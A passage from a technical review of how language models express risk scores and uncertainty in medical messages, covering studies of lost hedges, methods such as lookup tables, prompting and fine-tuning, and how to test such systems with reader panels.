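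Failure to recognise hedges can explain only part of this. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini a short passage and asked how certain a finding was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. When it wrote patient letters with the ordinary prompt, it kept the original level of certainty for only 39% of the findings it mentioned. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was at least 82% for every combination of model, task and prompt, so it did not reveal the problem either.

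The exact rates are less certain, and the four together leave between 8% and 14% of the findings unaccounted for. About a third of the pairs are plain negations, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain no hedge, so the share of real hedges that disappeared could be quite different from 43%. The researchers' list of hedges also comes from clinicians' language. It includes "may be" and "might be" but not "may have", which is natural in a letter to a patient ("you may have pneumonia"). If they used the same list to score the letters, they would have counted some hedged sentences as definite.

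Other results suggest a much lower rate. When Belem and colleagues extended their test to whole X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of 2–5% of the sentences. Claude Haiku changed 3.4%, whereas in Du and colleagues' ordinary letters it removed the hedge from 45% of the findings it mentioned. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first covers all sentences in the X-ray reports, most of which are plain observations with no hedge to remove. The X-ray texts were also shorter, averaging 71 words compared with 572 for the clinical passages. Belem and colleagues caution that they haven't properly checked their method for whole documents against human judgements.

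A third study, *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether edits to a radiology report changed the summary written for the patient. The researchers replaced terms in 300 reports, including words for diagnostic certainty, and had six models summarise the original and edited versions. For GPT-5 mini, the best of the six, 22% of the altered certainty terms had no detectable effect on the summary. Its summaries of these reports preserved the stated certainty about 85% of the time, according to another language model used as a judge. The judge agreed with radiologists only moderately, but about as well as two radiologists agreed with each other.

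These estimates are too far apart for a single figure on how often patients see a hedge disappear. But all three studies found dropped hedges in models that hospitals could use, and two found that certainty increased more often than it fell.

### How "pneumonia is possible" becomes a fact

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 15% risk of pneumonia and a language model enters "pneumonia is possible" in her record. Doctors routinely use "possible" for a diagnosis they still need to check, though Kent would have objected to the word. One model then summarises the record for the next doctor, and another turns the summary into a letter.

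| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| record | "Opacity in the left lung. Pneumonia is possible." |
| summary | "Left lung opacity suggestive of pneumonia." |
| letter | "Your X-ray showed pneumonia, an infection of the lung." |

Each step looks like a reasonable edit. "Suggestive of" is ordinary medical language, but Du and colleagues classify it as "probable", one level above "possible". The model that writes the letter then replaces a technical phrase with a simple verb. It receives only the summary, so it can't restore the 15% or the original "possible". The letter would pass a check for invented diagnoses, because pneumonia appears in all three texts.

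If the patient believes the letter, she now puts her risk at 100% instead of 15%, an error of 85 percentage points. Writing "unlikely" for the same score would cause an error of 3 to 29 points, depending on which study of readers the tester used. Losing the hedge later can therefore cause a much larger error than choosing a slightly wrong one at the start.

Du and colleagues' rates give a rough idea of how often this could happen. With ordinary prompts, the summary removes the hedge in 39% of cases and keeps the certainty the same in 44%, and the letter then removes the hedge from 43% of the findings that still have one. If both texts mention pneumonia, the probability that the patient reads it as a fact is about

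0.39 + 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.58.

With guarded prompts, the figure is 0.26 + 0.60 × 0.37, or 48%. The calculation assumes the two steps are independent, but the slower build-up in the X-ray chains suggests they aren't. If the same sentences are prone to losing their hedges at both steps, the figure for ordinary prompts would be closer to 43%, the rate for the letter alone. It would be lower still if Du and colleagues mistook some plain-language hedges for definite statements.

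The direction of the error depends on the first phrase. When the wording becomes more certain, "pneumonia is possible" becomes "you have pneumonia", and "pneumonia is unlikely" becomes "you don't have pneumonia". The second error is only 15 points, but it could be more dangerous if the patient ignores a worsening cough because the letter ruled out the disease. Measuring certainty alone doesn't distinguish the two errors, since both letters sound more certain than the record.

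A percentage might be preserved more often than a phrase, because a model can copy "15%" exactly and a changed number is easy to detect. However, the rewriting studies focused on verbal hedges, so they don't show whether "a 15% risk of pneumonia" would stay unchanged when the text is summarized and then turned into a letter to the patient. The same uncertainty applies to fixing a model's hedges by having it rewrite its own text.

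## Training and correcting the choice of words

If a language model describes risks badly, its designer can take the choice of phrase away from it, give it better instructions, edit its text afterwards or retrain it. Researchers developed most of these methods to make a model's hedges match its confidence in its own answers, or how often those answers are right. When the risk score comes from a classifier, some steps are unnecessary and others need changing.

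### A fixed table with the number beside the phrase

The simplest remedy is to let ordinary software choose the phrase. It looks up the risk score in a table and inserts the matching phrase into a sentence that the language model can't edit. A score of 15% then gets the same phrase every time, whatever the disease, the patient's tone or the model's own estimate.

The cut-offs can come from data on how readers interpret the phrases. People in the pooled health studies took "unlikely" to mean 18%, and Mosteller and Youtz's rule puts "very unlikely" at 9%. If the next phrase up is "about even", at 50%, and the table switches phrases halfway between neighbouring values, "unlikely" covers scores from 13.5% to 34%. The word suits both the patient with a 15% risk and a patient with a 22% risk. But if doctors start treatment at a 20% risk, the two patients need different advice and hear the same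 phrase.

Printing the number solves this problem, as in "It is unlikely that you have this disease (15 in 100 people with results like yours have it)." In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, putting the official range in brackets roughly doubled the overlap between readers' interpretations and the official meaning. The number also makes the jumps at the cut-offs less misleading. A patient whose score rises from 13% to 14% moves from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and she can see only from the number that her score has barely changed.

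The phrase still has to match the number, because the word "common" raised people's estimates of side effects even when the correct figure appeared beside it. Software should insert both the phrase and the figure, so that the model cannot miscopy the figure.

### Prompting with a word list

If the model must write the sentence itself, a designer can start with a better prompt. *MetaFaith* uses one language model to write instructions for another. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a master prompt and writes ten system prompts that follow one of three strategies. Depending on the strategy, each system prompt contains an instruction to reflect on confidence before answering, a claim that the target model has an excellent sense of its own uncertainty, or that claim along with a list of 17 phrases and their probabilities.

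The probabilities are the average answers from the survey in *Perception of Probability Words*, most copied to 15 or more decimal places. The table shows how much the list and the claim about self-awareness each contributed on the PopQA questions, scored by cMFG, which measures how well wording matches confidence. Where two figures appear, there is one for each of the two writers' prompts.

| Model | Plain request to hedge | Word list only | Self-awareness only | Both |
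|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The paper concludes that the claim about self-awareness is crucial, but the word list alone produced between half and four-fifths of the full gain. No score is higher than 0.75, which a model would get by calling every answer "about even". The prompts clearly changed how the models hedged, but these averages are weak evidence that the hedges followed the models' confidence. Three graduate students compared three models' answers to 40 questions and preferred the new hedging to the hedging produced by the plain request in 83% of cases. This suggests that the answers were more useful to read, though a reader can like a hedge that is too strong or too weak.

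The researchers had also tried 12 other prompting strategies, such as giving the model a shy personality, promising it a reward and telling it to imagine being a light bulb that dims when unsure. The best of these raised a model's average score by about 0.08 over the plain request.

To put a classifier's score into words, a designer can keep the list of phrases in the MetaFaith prompts and drop the part about the model's own uncertainty, which isn't needed. The list could help, because the models in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment received the phrases without being told what probability each one stood for. For a score of 15%, the closest phrase on the list is "chances are slight", at 14.4%. However, the list has nothing between "probably not" (24.7%) and "about even" (50.7%), so a 38% risk is about 13 points from the nearest phrase. The MetaFaith prompts also allow "other similar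 phrases", which is sensible for trivia but would let a medical chatbot depart from the list at any time.

### Swapping one phrase for another

Prompts don't help with text that already exists or that comes from a writer the designer can't instruct. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding which phrases such a writer should replace, and applies it first to radiologists.

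They treat each phrase as a Beta curve, fitted to a survey of how radiologists interpret it, so that the disagreement between readers isn't lost. The researchers then compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on CT scans of the same patients, using the more detailed CT scans as the truth. For every pair of phrases k and l, they calculated a cost,

C(k, l) = [error if l replaces k − current error] / a(k),

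where the error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the finding was really there, and a(k) is the share of all statements that use phrase k. Suppose "likely" makes up 20% of a radiologist's statements and replacing it with "may" would reduce the average error from ten points to eight. The cost is −2/0.2, or −10 points. An algorithm then picks the set of replacements with the lowest total cost, with a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much.

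The radiologists tended to understate the chance of a finding when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and to overstate it when they used strong ones such as "likely". The method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may" for edema (fluid in the lungs), and "absent" with "may" for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung).

The researchers also applied it to language models that chose phrases to express confidence in their answers. The table gives the average calibration error, in percentage points, for a set of science questions and for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

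| Model | Science, before | Science, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 6 | 28 | 7 |

The method helped a great deal where the error was large but didn't help where it was already small. Older methods that adjust numbers did about as well, but they don't indicate which word a writer should use.

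This method corrects phrases against outcomes, so if it were used on a classifier's scores, the message would no longer report the score itself. Suppose a model writes "unlikely" for scores of 15%, but 25 of every 100 patients with that score turn out to have the disease. The method would replace "unlikely" with a phrase that means about 25%. The patient would get a better estimate, but her doctor would see a phrase that didn't match the score and might never learn that the classifier was wrong. Correcting the classifier first and then putting the corrected score into words is cleaner.

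To correct only the wording, a designer could have the method compare phrases with risk scores instead of outcomes. But swapping phrases can't restore distinctions the model has lost. If the model wrote "unlikely" for scores of both 15% and 35%, the best single replacement would mean about 25% and be ten points off for both. The method can also recommend changing, for example, a random 30% of the uses of "likely". The researchers chose settings that make such splits rare, which keeps the recommendations easy to interpret. With risk scores, any remaining split would give different phrases to patients with the same score. A lookup table that assigns a phrase to each score avoids both problems.

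### Rewriting with retrieved hedges

A hedge can mean different things in different sentences, and one sentence can contain several. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model rewrite the whole answer, using suitable hedges as a guide.

Their system starts by estimating how confident the original answer is. The estimate can come from its wording, from the probabilities of its words or from how many of 20 sampled answers agree with it. It is again a Beta curve, with a mean μ. The system corrects the mean with Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that it learns from questions with known answers:

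μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b),

where logit(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)), σ reverses that conversion, and w and b are the two learned numbers. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.3, for example, an answer with a confidence of 90% gets a new target of 69%.

The system then searches a collection of hedges for ones that match the target. To build the collection, the researchers had a model insert each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models each rated how confident every sentence sounded three times, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge. The search first selects the 30 hedges with means closest to the target's, then keeps the five whose curves are most similar to the target in position and width. An editing model receives these five hedges and the original answer and writes the new version.

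The researchers tested five models on three sets of questions. When they used agreement between sampled answers as the measure of confidence, calibration error fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. When the editing model received only the target curve, without the retrieved hedges, and had to find its own words, its output followed the target much less closely and had a larger calibration error.

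With retrieval, the rank correlation between the target and the confidence of the rewritten answer was above 0.9. However, the same three models rated both the hedges and the rewritten answers. If their ratings of a phrase were all wrong in the same way, the system would choose that phrase wrongly and still score well. Such shared errors probably don't fully explain the result, because the models' ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a separate test.

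With a classifier, the risk score can replace the estimated confidence, and the search for hedges can work as before. However, the width of a hedge's curve describes how much readers disagree about the phrase, whereas the width of a classifier's curve describes how uncertain the risk estimate is. For the patient whose 15% score could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 28%, matching the widths would favour a phrase that some readers take as 8% and others as 28%. Each reader would have a single number in mind and would not learn that the estimate was uncertain. A designer should match only the mean and describe the uncertainty in a separate sentence.

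The editing model could also change something else while rewriting. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing models often strengthen claims, and an editor that corrects the sentence about disease could remove a "may" from the one about treatment. Yeh and colleagues checked that the rewritten answers kept their meaning, but most of those answers were only a sentence long.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

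Training changes how the model writes in the first place. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers after adding suitable hedges. It needs no correct answers, because the aim is to match the model's confidence, right or wrong. They create the training examples in five steps:

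1. The model answers a question.
2. The answer is divided into separate assertions.
3. Other sampled answers to the same question show how confident the model is in each assertion.
4. A table gives the hedge for that level of confidence.
5. The hedged assertions form the new answer.

Suppose the model names Woody Allen as the director of a film, and three of its nine other answers name someone else. Its confidence is 6/9, or 67%, so the training example becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film." The researchers repeated this for ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA. They skipped the second step because nearly all the answers contained a single assertion.

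They based the main table on a review of how people interpret 35 phrases, and they also tried an alternative.

| Confidence | Main table | Alternative table |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | highly improbable |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | improbable |
| 20–30% | unlikely | doubtful |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 40–55% | possible | maybe |
| 55–70% | likely | reasonably possible |
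| 70–80% | quite likely | good chance |
| 80–90% | very likely | highly probable |
| 90–100% | certain | definite |

In one version of the training data, another model rewrote the sentence to include the hedge. In a second version, which took less compute to produce, a separate hedge such as "It is likely." followed the unchanged answer. The next table shows cMFG on new questions from PopQA.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
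|---|---|---|---|
| untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| untrained, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| trained, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| trained, hedge within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78, which is good evidence that it learned to match phrases to its confidence. If it had used the same mix of phrases regardless of its confidence, it would have scored about 0.64, taking each phrase to mean the middle of its band. The best scores are only just above the 0.75 for always saying "about even", but that is the wrong comparison because the trained models varied their wording a great deal.

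The skill carried over to two other sets of questions, where the same model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version. Creating the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, which a hospital could afford.

The scores don't show that the table is good. GPT-5 judged how confident each answer sounded, and the researchers gave it the same table they had used for training. When they trained a model on the alternative table, they changed the judge's examples to match, and the model scored 0.80. A model can therefore score well by learning a table that would mislead people.

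With the main table, OLMo 2 13B attached "impossible" to 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. One answer was that it was "almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", which turned the model's own low-confidence guess into a denial.

### A dataset of human-rated hedges

Human ratings could provide a better check on such tables. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four large models write answers at five levels of confidence, then recruited online workers to rate 10,000 of the answers from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. The answers have more varied wording than the usual lists of phrases, including "if memory serves" and "my best guess is".

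To filter the ratings, the researchers identified workers who followed the instructions carefully, calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings for each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 answers still had the three ratings needed for the final test set. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from people who read the phrase differently. The dataset is therefore a reasonable guide to average readings but a poor guide to how much patients disagree.

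Tao and colleagues used the ratings outside the test set to train a small model that estimates how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. It ran in just over a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes. A developer could use such a model to check every message before a patient sees it, or to score millions of sentences during training.

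They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3 8B, but didn't use the human ratings as training targets. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions to estimate the model's uncertainty, assigned each question to one of five levels, and trained the model on sentences that larger models had written for that level. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, and the chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing.

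| Questions and version | Calibration error | Right answer sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, untrained | 78 | 48% |
| SimpleQA, asked to hedge | 72 | 66% |
| SimpleQA, trained | 76 | 58% |
| NQ-Open, untrained | 44 | 50% |
| NQ-Open, asked to hedge | 41 | 57% |
| NQ-Open, trained | 28 | 73% |

Training worked well on NQ-Open, a set of ordinary search questions. On SimpleQA, which is much harder and was the source of the training questions, asking the untrained model to hedge worked better than training. This is possibly because the larger models had seen the correct answers when they wrote the training sentences, so Qwen was learning to hedge facts that it often didn't know. Eikema and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models only on answers that the models had given themselves.

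### Rewarding what the reader learns

These training methods score or choose the hedge, but a patient's belief depends on the whole message. Neil Band and colleagues addressed this earlier, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by training a model to write longer passages containing several claims. They rewarded the model when a simulated reader could use the passage to make good forecasts about related questions. An overconfident passage led the reader to bad forecasts and received a lower reward.

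The same idea would suit a risk score. If the score is p and the reader believes q after reading the message, a standard reward is

S(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the model's expected reward is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the reader believes the score. For a score of 15%, the rewards are as follows.

| Reader's belief | Reward |
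|---|---|
| 1% | −0.70 |
| 5% | −0.49 |
| 15% | −0.42 |
| 25% | −0.45 |
| 50% | −0.69 |

If the risk score is 15%, readers who believe 5% and 25% are both ten points out, but the reward is lower for 5%. The formula therefore penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same amount, which is often appropriate in medicine. Sentences that contain no probability phrase also affect the reward. If "there is no need to worry" lowers the reader's estimate from 15% to 5%, the reward falls.

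The reward has to be based on the classifier's score, not on what later happened to the patient. Otherwise the model would learn to correct the classifier's mistakes without any indication in the text. The simulated reader also has to resemble real patients, because the model will learn whatever wording produces the right belief in that reader. If the reader took "common" to mean 5%, the model would learn to call a 5% risk "common", and most patients would greatly overestimate the risk.

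### Replacing confidence with the risk score

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning seems easier to adapt, because only one of its steps depends on the model's confidence. Eikema and colleagues tested it on factual questions, so using it for a classifier's scores is a proposal. The steps would become:

1. The model receives a risk score and a patient's details and drafts a message.
2. Software marks the statements about whether the patient has the disease.
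3. The risk score takes the place of the confidence estimated from repeated answers.
4. A table made for the intended readers gives the phrase.
5. The phrase goes into the marked statements, and the model trains on the score, the patient's details and the finished message.

Work by Sabrina Mielke and colleagues from 2022, which Eikema and colleagues describe, is a partial precedent. A separate predictor estimated whether a chatbot's answer was correct, and that estimate controlled the hedge. Like a classifier's score, the estimate came from outside the text, but it concerned the chatbot's answer rather than an event in the world.

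The adapted version would take less compute than the original, because the prompt already contains the number that the original samples ten answers to find. It should also be easier to learn, because the model only has to read that number and follow a table.

The choice of examples would matter more. If high scores always came with alarming notes, the model could learn to base its phrase on the notes rather than the score. The training set should pair the same notes with scores of 5%, 15% and 60%, and the same score with calm and frightened patients, different diseases and notes that contradict it. The correct phrase would change only with the score, which would discourage the model from mixing its own opinion into the report. Statements about the tool itself, such as "the tool estimates a 15% risk", should stay unhedged.

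Using the published table here would be dangerous. The next table lists some risk scores, the phrases the published table gives for them, and how people read those phrases. The readings of "impossible" and "certain" come from Mosteller and Youtz, and the others come from the health review.

| Risk score | Phrase in the main table | Average reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | impossible | 1% | −8 points |
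| 24% | unlikely | 18% | −6 points |
| 50% | possible | 43% | −7 points |
| 60% | likely | 72% | +12 points |
| 85% | very likely | 84% | −1 point |
| 92% | certain | 95% | +3 points |

The error for the 9% risk could do the most harm, though it isn't the largest. Suppose the score is for cancer and the classifier is calibrated. Out of 1,000 patients with that score, about 90 have cancer, but all 1,000 would read that cancer was impossible. Many would reasonably decline another test. The patient with a 15% risk would be misled almost as badly, since the table describes her disease as "almost impossible".

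The band probably causes little trouble in trivia, where a model with less than 10% confidence in an answer is usually wrong and the reader loses nothing by ignoring it. With diseases, small probabilities often matter. The alternative table starts with "highly improbable" and scored slightly higher in the original experiment, so dropping "impossible" doesn't seem to lower the score. But it still labels a 92% risk "definite", and it uses the same phrase for a 0.1% risk as for a 9% risk, which is 90 times higher. A medical table needs narrower bands at the low end and should leave out "impossible" and "certain".

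### Whether a lookup table makes training unnecessary

The adapted method depends on a good table, so for a standard results letter, software should use that table directly. Software applies the table without error, anyone can inspect the table, and changing a phrase takes a minute. A trained model may still make mistakes, and it must be retrained whenever the table changes.

The table doesn't cover follow-up questions. A patient who reads "unlikely (15%)" may reply, "So I don't have it?" The model then has to answer in its own words, and "No, you should be fine" would undo the earlier careful wording. A designer can't prepare a sentence for every question, but training examples can include follow-up questions as well as first messages. A reward based on what the reader believes would also cover the advice and reassurance around the phrase.

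A phrase chosen from the table can also be lost when a model later rewrites the message. The models in Du and colleagues' tests often dropped hedges from summaries and patient letters, even when instructed to keep them. Training the model that writes the first message wouldn't help if a different model writes the letter. The hospital would have to train that model too, on examples that keep both the phrase and the number, or have software compare the finished letter with the original score.

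Training also doesn't have to tie a model to one table. Eikema and colleagues trained a model on a random mixture of their two tables, and it scored 0.80, as high as a model trained on the alternative table alone. A developer could also put a table in every training prompt, vary it between examples, and train the model to follow the one it is given. The hospital could then use different phrases for doctors and patients without retraining the model.

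How much training or correction is worthwhile depends on the model. GPT-5.4 already puts simulated risks in almost perfect order, so a table in the prompt may be enough. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient records private, has more reason to train it. Most of the small models in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment ordered the risks badly even when the prompt contained the correct number.

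## How to test a system that words risk scores

A lookup table, a prompt and a trained model can all produce messages that mislead patients, so a hospital has to test whichever one it chooses. Each published measure detects some faults and misses others. Scoring a few deliberately faulty systems on the same risks is the easiest way to see which faults each measure misses.

### Three faulty systems

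Three hypothetical systems use the IPCC's seven phrases to describe ten risk scores, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. The constant system always writes "about as likely as not". The overstating system writes the phrase one step higher in likelihood than the one whose midpoint is nearest to the score. The unstable system writes the phrase one step above that nearest phrase in half of its runs and one step below it in the other half, so its errors nearly cancel out.

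| Score | Nearest phrase | One phrase up | One phrase down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | very unlikely | unlikely | exceptionally unlikely |
| 15%, 25% | unlikely | about as likely as not | very unlikely |
| 35% to 65% | about as likely as not | likely | unlikely |
| 75%, 85% | likely | very likely | about as likely as not |
| 95% | very likely | virtually certain | likely |

If p is the score and m is the midpoint of the phrase's range, the signed error is the average of m − p, and the absolute error is the average of |m − p|. A positive signed error means that the system overstates the risk on average. If doctors treat the disease at a risk of 20% or more, a decision is wrong when p and m fall on different sides of 20%. The table is based on the assumption that every reader takes a phrase to mean the midpoint of its range, and it includes the nearest-phrase rule for comparison.

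| Measure | Nearest phrase | Constant | Overstating | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Ordering score | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Signed error | −0.3 points | −0.5 points | +23.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Absolute error | 6.0 points | 25.0 points | 23.7 points | 23.9 points |
| Wrong decisions out of ten | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Measuring consistency identifies only the unstable system. In ten runs, that system writes one phrase five times and another five times, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs match.

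The ordering score reveals a problem only with the constant system. The unstable system gets the same 0.83 as the nearest-phrase rule because it keeps the risks in order within each run, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues calculated their score separately for each repetition. Pooling the runs lowers the score only to 0.80. The share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 100% to 80%, but the pooled answers use all seven phrases instead of five, which removes the vocabulary penalty.

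The signed error reveals a problem only in the overstating system. The absolute error is high for all three systems but almost the same for each, so a tester who sees an error of 24 points still has to find out what went wrong.

Measures from related research have similar gaps. If the overstating system converted each phrase back to the average of the scores it uses that phrase for, its round-trip error would be only six points, no worse than the nearest-phrase rule's. The constant system would score 0.75 on cMFG if the risk score replaced the model's confidence.

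### Wrong decisions at the threshold

The nearest-phrase rule and the overstating system each lead to one wrong decision. The nearest-phrase rule translates a 25% risk as "unlikely", a phrase with a midpoint of 16.5%, so a patient who needs treatment goes without it. The overstating system translates a 15% risk as "about as likely as not", so a patient gets treatment she doesn't need.

A tester can also weigh how much each wrong decision matters. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and h the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when pb is greater than (1 − p)h, which puts the threshold at

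t = h/(b + h).

A wrong decision at risk p then costs

|pb − (1 − p)h| = (b + h)|p − t|.

The loss is proportional to the distance between the score and the threshold. For a threshold of 20%, the losses for the ten patients add up as follows, in units of (b + h)/100.

| System | Needless treatment | Missed treatment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest phrase | none | 25% | 5 |
| constant | 5%, 15% | none | 20 |
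| overstating | 15% | none | 5 |
| unstable, one phrase up | 15% | none | 5 |
| unstable, one phrase down | none | 25%, 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% | 125 |

The unstable system has an average loss of 65, although its signed error is the smallest. The overstating system looks harmless here only because nearly all of its errors stay on one side of the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 70%, it would lead to needless treatment for the four patients with risks of 35% to 65%.

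Real readers don't all take a phrase to mean its midpoint. In the survey data that Liu and Cohan use, the median reading of "unlikely" is exactly 20%, so at least half of those readers would put a patient described that way at or above the treatment threshold. If the patient's score is 15%, the median reading is only five points too high, but at least half of the readers would make the wrong decision. A tester should count wrong decisions reader by reader, because an average can hide them.

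The test result also depends on the mix of patients. Ten evenly spaced scores make the constant system look better than it is, because its phrase happens to match the middle of their range. Suppose that, of 100 patients in a screening programme, 60 have a score of 5%, 20 have 15%, 10 have 25%, 5 have 35% and 5 have 45%.

| System | Signed error | Wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| nearest phrase | +0.4 points | 10 |
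| constant | +37.0 points | 80 |
| overstating | +20.6 points | 20 |
| unstable | +5.8 points | 20 |

The constant system's signed error was close to zero on evenly spread scores, but in this group the system overstates the average risk by 37 points.

### Choosing the cases

Published experiments supply most of the parts of a better test, but they were built for other purposes and need some additions.

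| Part of the test | Published precedent | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| scores | evenly spaced or random numbers | real classifier scores, mostly low |
| topics | six contexts with different stakes | the same scores in every combination of topic and severity |
| model's own view | true and false statements | notes that agree or disagree with the score |
| form of answer | a phrase from a list | the list and a full message for the same case |
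| readers | people who give a number for a phrase | intended readers who give a number and a decision for the message |

The scores should come from the classifier's own records. A useful set for a 20% threshold might be 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 18%, 22%, 25%, 40%, 70% and 95%. Most of these are below the threshold, and 18% and 22% are just either side of it. The hospital can weight the results by how often each range of scores occurs among its patients. It can also report each range separately, so that good results in common ranges don't hide bad results in rare ones.

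Each score should appear in several topics, with a mild and a severe version of each topic. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had no medium-stakes event that affected many people, and they note that this uneven design kept them from formally testing how stakes and the number of people affected change the wording. Including every combination of the two would avoid the problem. The model's role should also stay the same, so that a doctor's report isn't compared with a gambler's.

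To test whether the model's own estimate of the risk affects its wording, the tester can attach three sets of notes to each score: one that suggests disease, one that suggests good health and one that is neutral. The tester first has to ask for the model's estimate in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the score, since seeing the score could change the estimate. Belem and colleagues similarly used true and false statements, although their models didn't have to write any phrases.

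Suppose the model's own estimate is 60% with the worrying notes and 5% with the reassuring ones. The score is 15% in both cases, but readers of the two messages take away 24% and 13%. The weight of the model's opinion is then

λ = (24 − 13)/(60 − 5) = 0.2.

A system that reports only the score would have a λ of zero. Readers should see only the message, because the notes could change their estimates directly.

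Finally, the model should answer each case twice, once by picking a phrase from a list and once by writing the full message. If readers estimate the risk at 18% from the phrase alone but at 8% from "It is unlikely that you have this disease, so there is no need to worry", the reassurance has lowered their estimate by ten points, which testing only the listed phrases would not reveal. If another model rewrites the message, readers should judge the final version, because hedges often disappear in rewriting.

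### A panel of intended readers

Three topics, two severities and three sets of notes make 18 cases for each of the 12 scores, or 216 messages in all. If 25 people read each message, the panel gives 5,400 answers. With 200 readers, each person reads 27 messages. Participants in the 2024 study by Belem and colleagues had a similar workload, each judging 28 sentences and seeing every phrase twice.

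Each score would then have 450 answers. Best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. With a similar spread, the margin of error for the average at each score would be

1.96 × 21/√450 = 1.9 points.

The true margin would be somewhat wider because the same people answer several times. The margin for a difference between mild and severe events at a single score would be about four points, so the test could detect a large effect of severity but might miss a small one at any one score.

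Belem and colleagues had people choose from 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, which is too coarse for a 0.1% risk. A better question for patients is "Out of 1,000 people who receive this message, how many do you think have the disease?" The panel should also say whether they would want treatment or another test, because researchers can't tell from a number alone whether the message sounded like advice.

To catch careless answers in their online survey, Tao and colleagues mixed five check questions into every 100 real ones, and rejected all of a worker's answers if those five were too far from expert ratings. But some checks used hedges, so a worker could fail by giving 99 to "I guess the answer is ...", which is probably carelessness but could be an unusual reading. A safer check is a message that states the number, such as "30 out of 1,000 people with this result have the disease". Anyone who answers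 900 has misread that message, however they interpret words like "unlikely".

The readers should resemble the messages' intended recipients in age, education and first language. A panel of students would be cheaper, but students may understand the wording better than the hospital's patients.

### Whether a language model can stand in for the readers

A developer may want to test a system after every change but can afford a panel of 200 people only once or twice a year. Many researchers therefore ask a language model to judge how confident a text sounds.

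Liu and Cohan compared eight judges with people's average ratings of 800 texts. The table shows four of the judges. The squared error is on a standardised scale, so it is meaningful only for comparing models.

| Judge | Correlation with people | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Even the best judge accounts for less than half of the variation in people's ratings (0.68² is 0.46). Newer models weren't better. GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-5's did but had twice the squared error, so a judge can rank messages fairly well and still rate them too high or too low.

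Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better when Liu and Cohan averaged its scores over 110 sentences for each of 16 common phrases. Every average was within eight points of people's median. That is accurate enough to check whether a system's phrases are roughly right overall, but it doesn't show that the judge is reliable on any single message.

Other studies report higher agreement, but the reasons for it limit what it means. The three small models that Yeh and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.85 with ratings from Tao and colleagues' dataset, which leaves out answers far from the average. Eikema and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5 and 100 ratings that they made themselves by following a published scale. This shows that GPT-5 can apply the scale, but patients may read the phrases differently.

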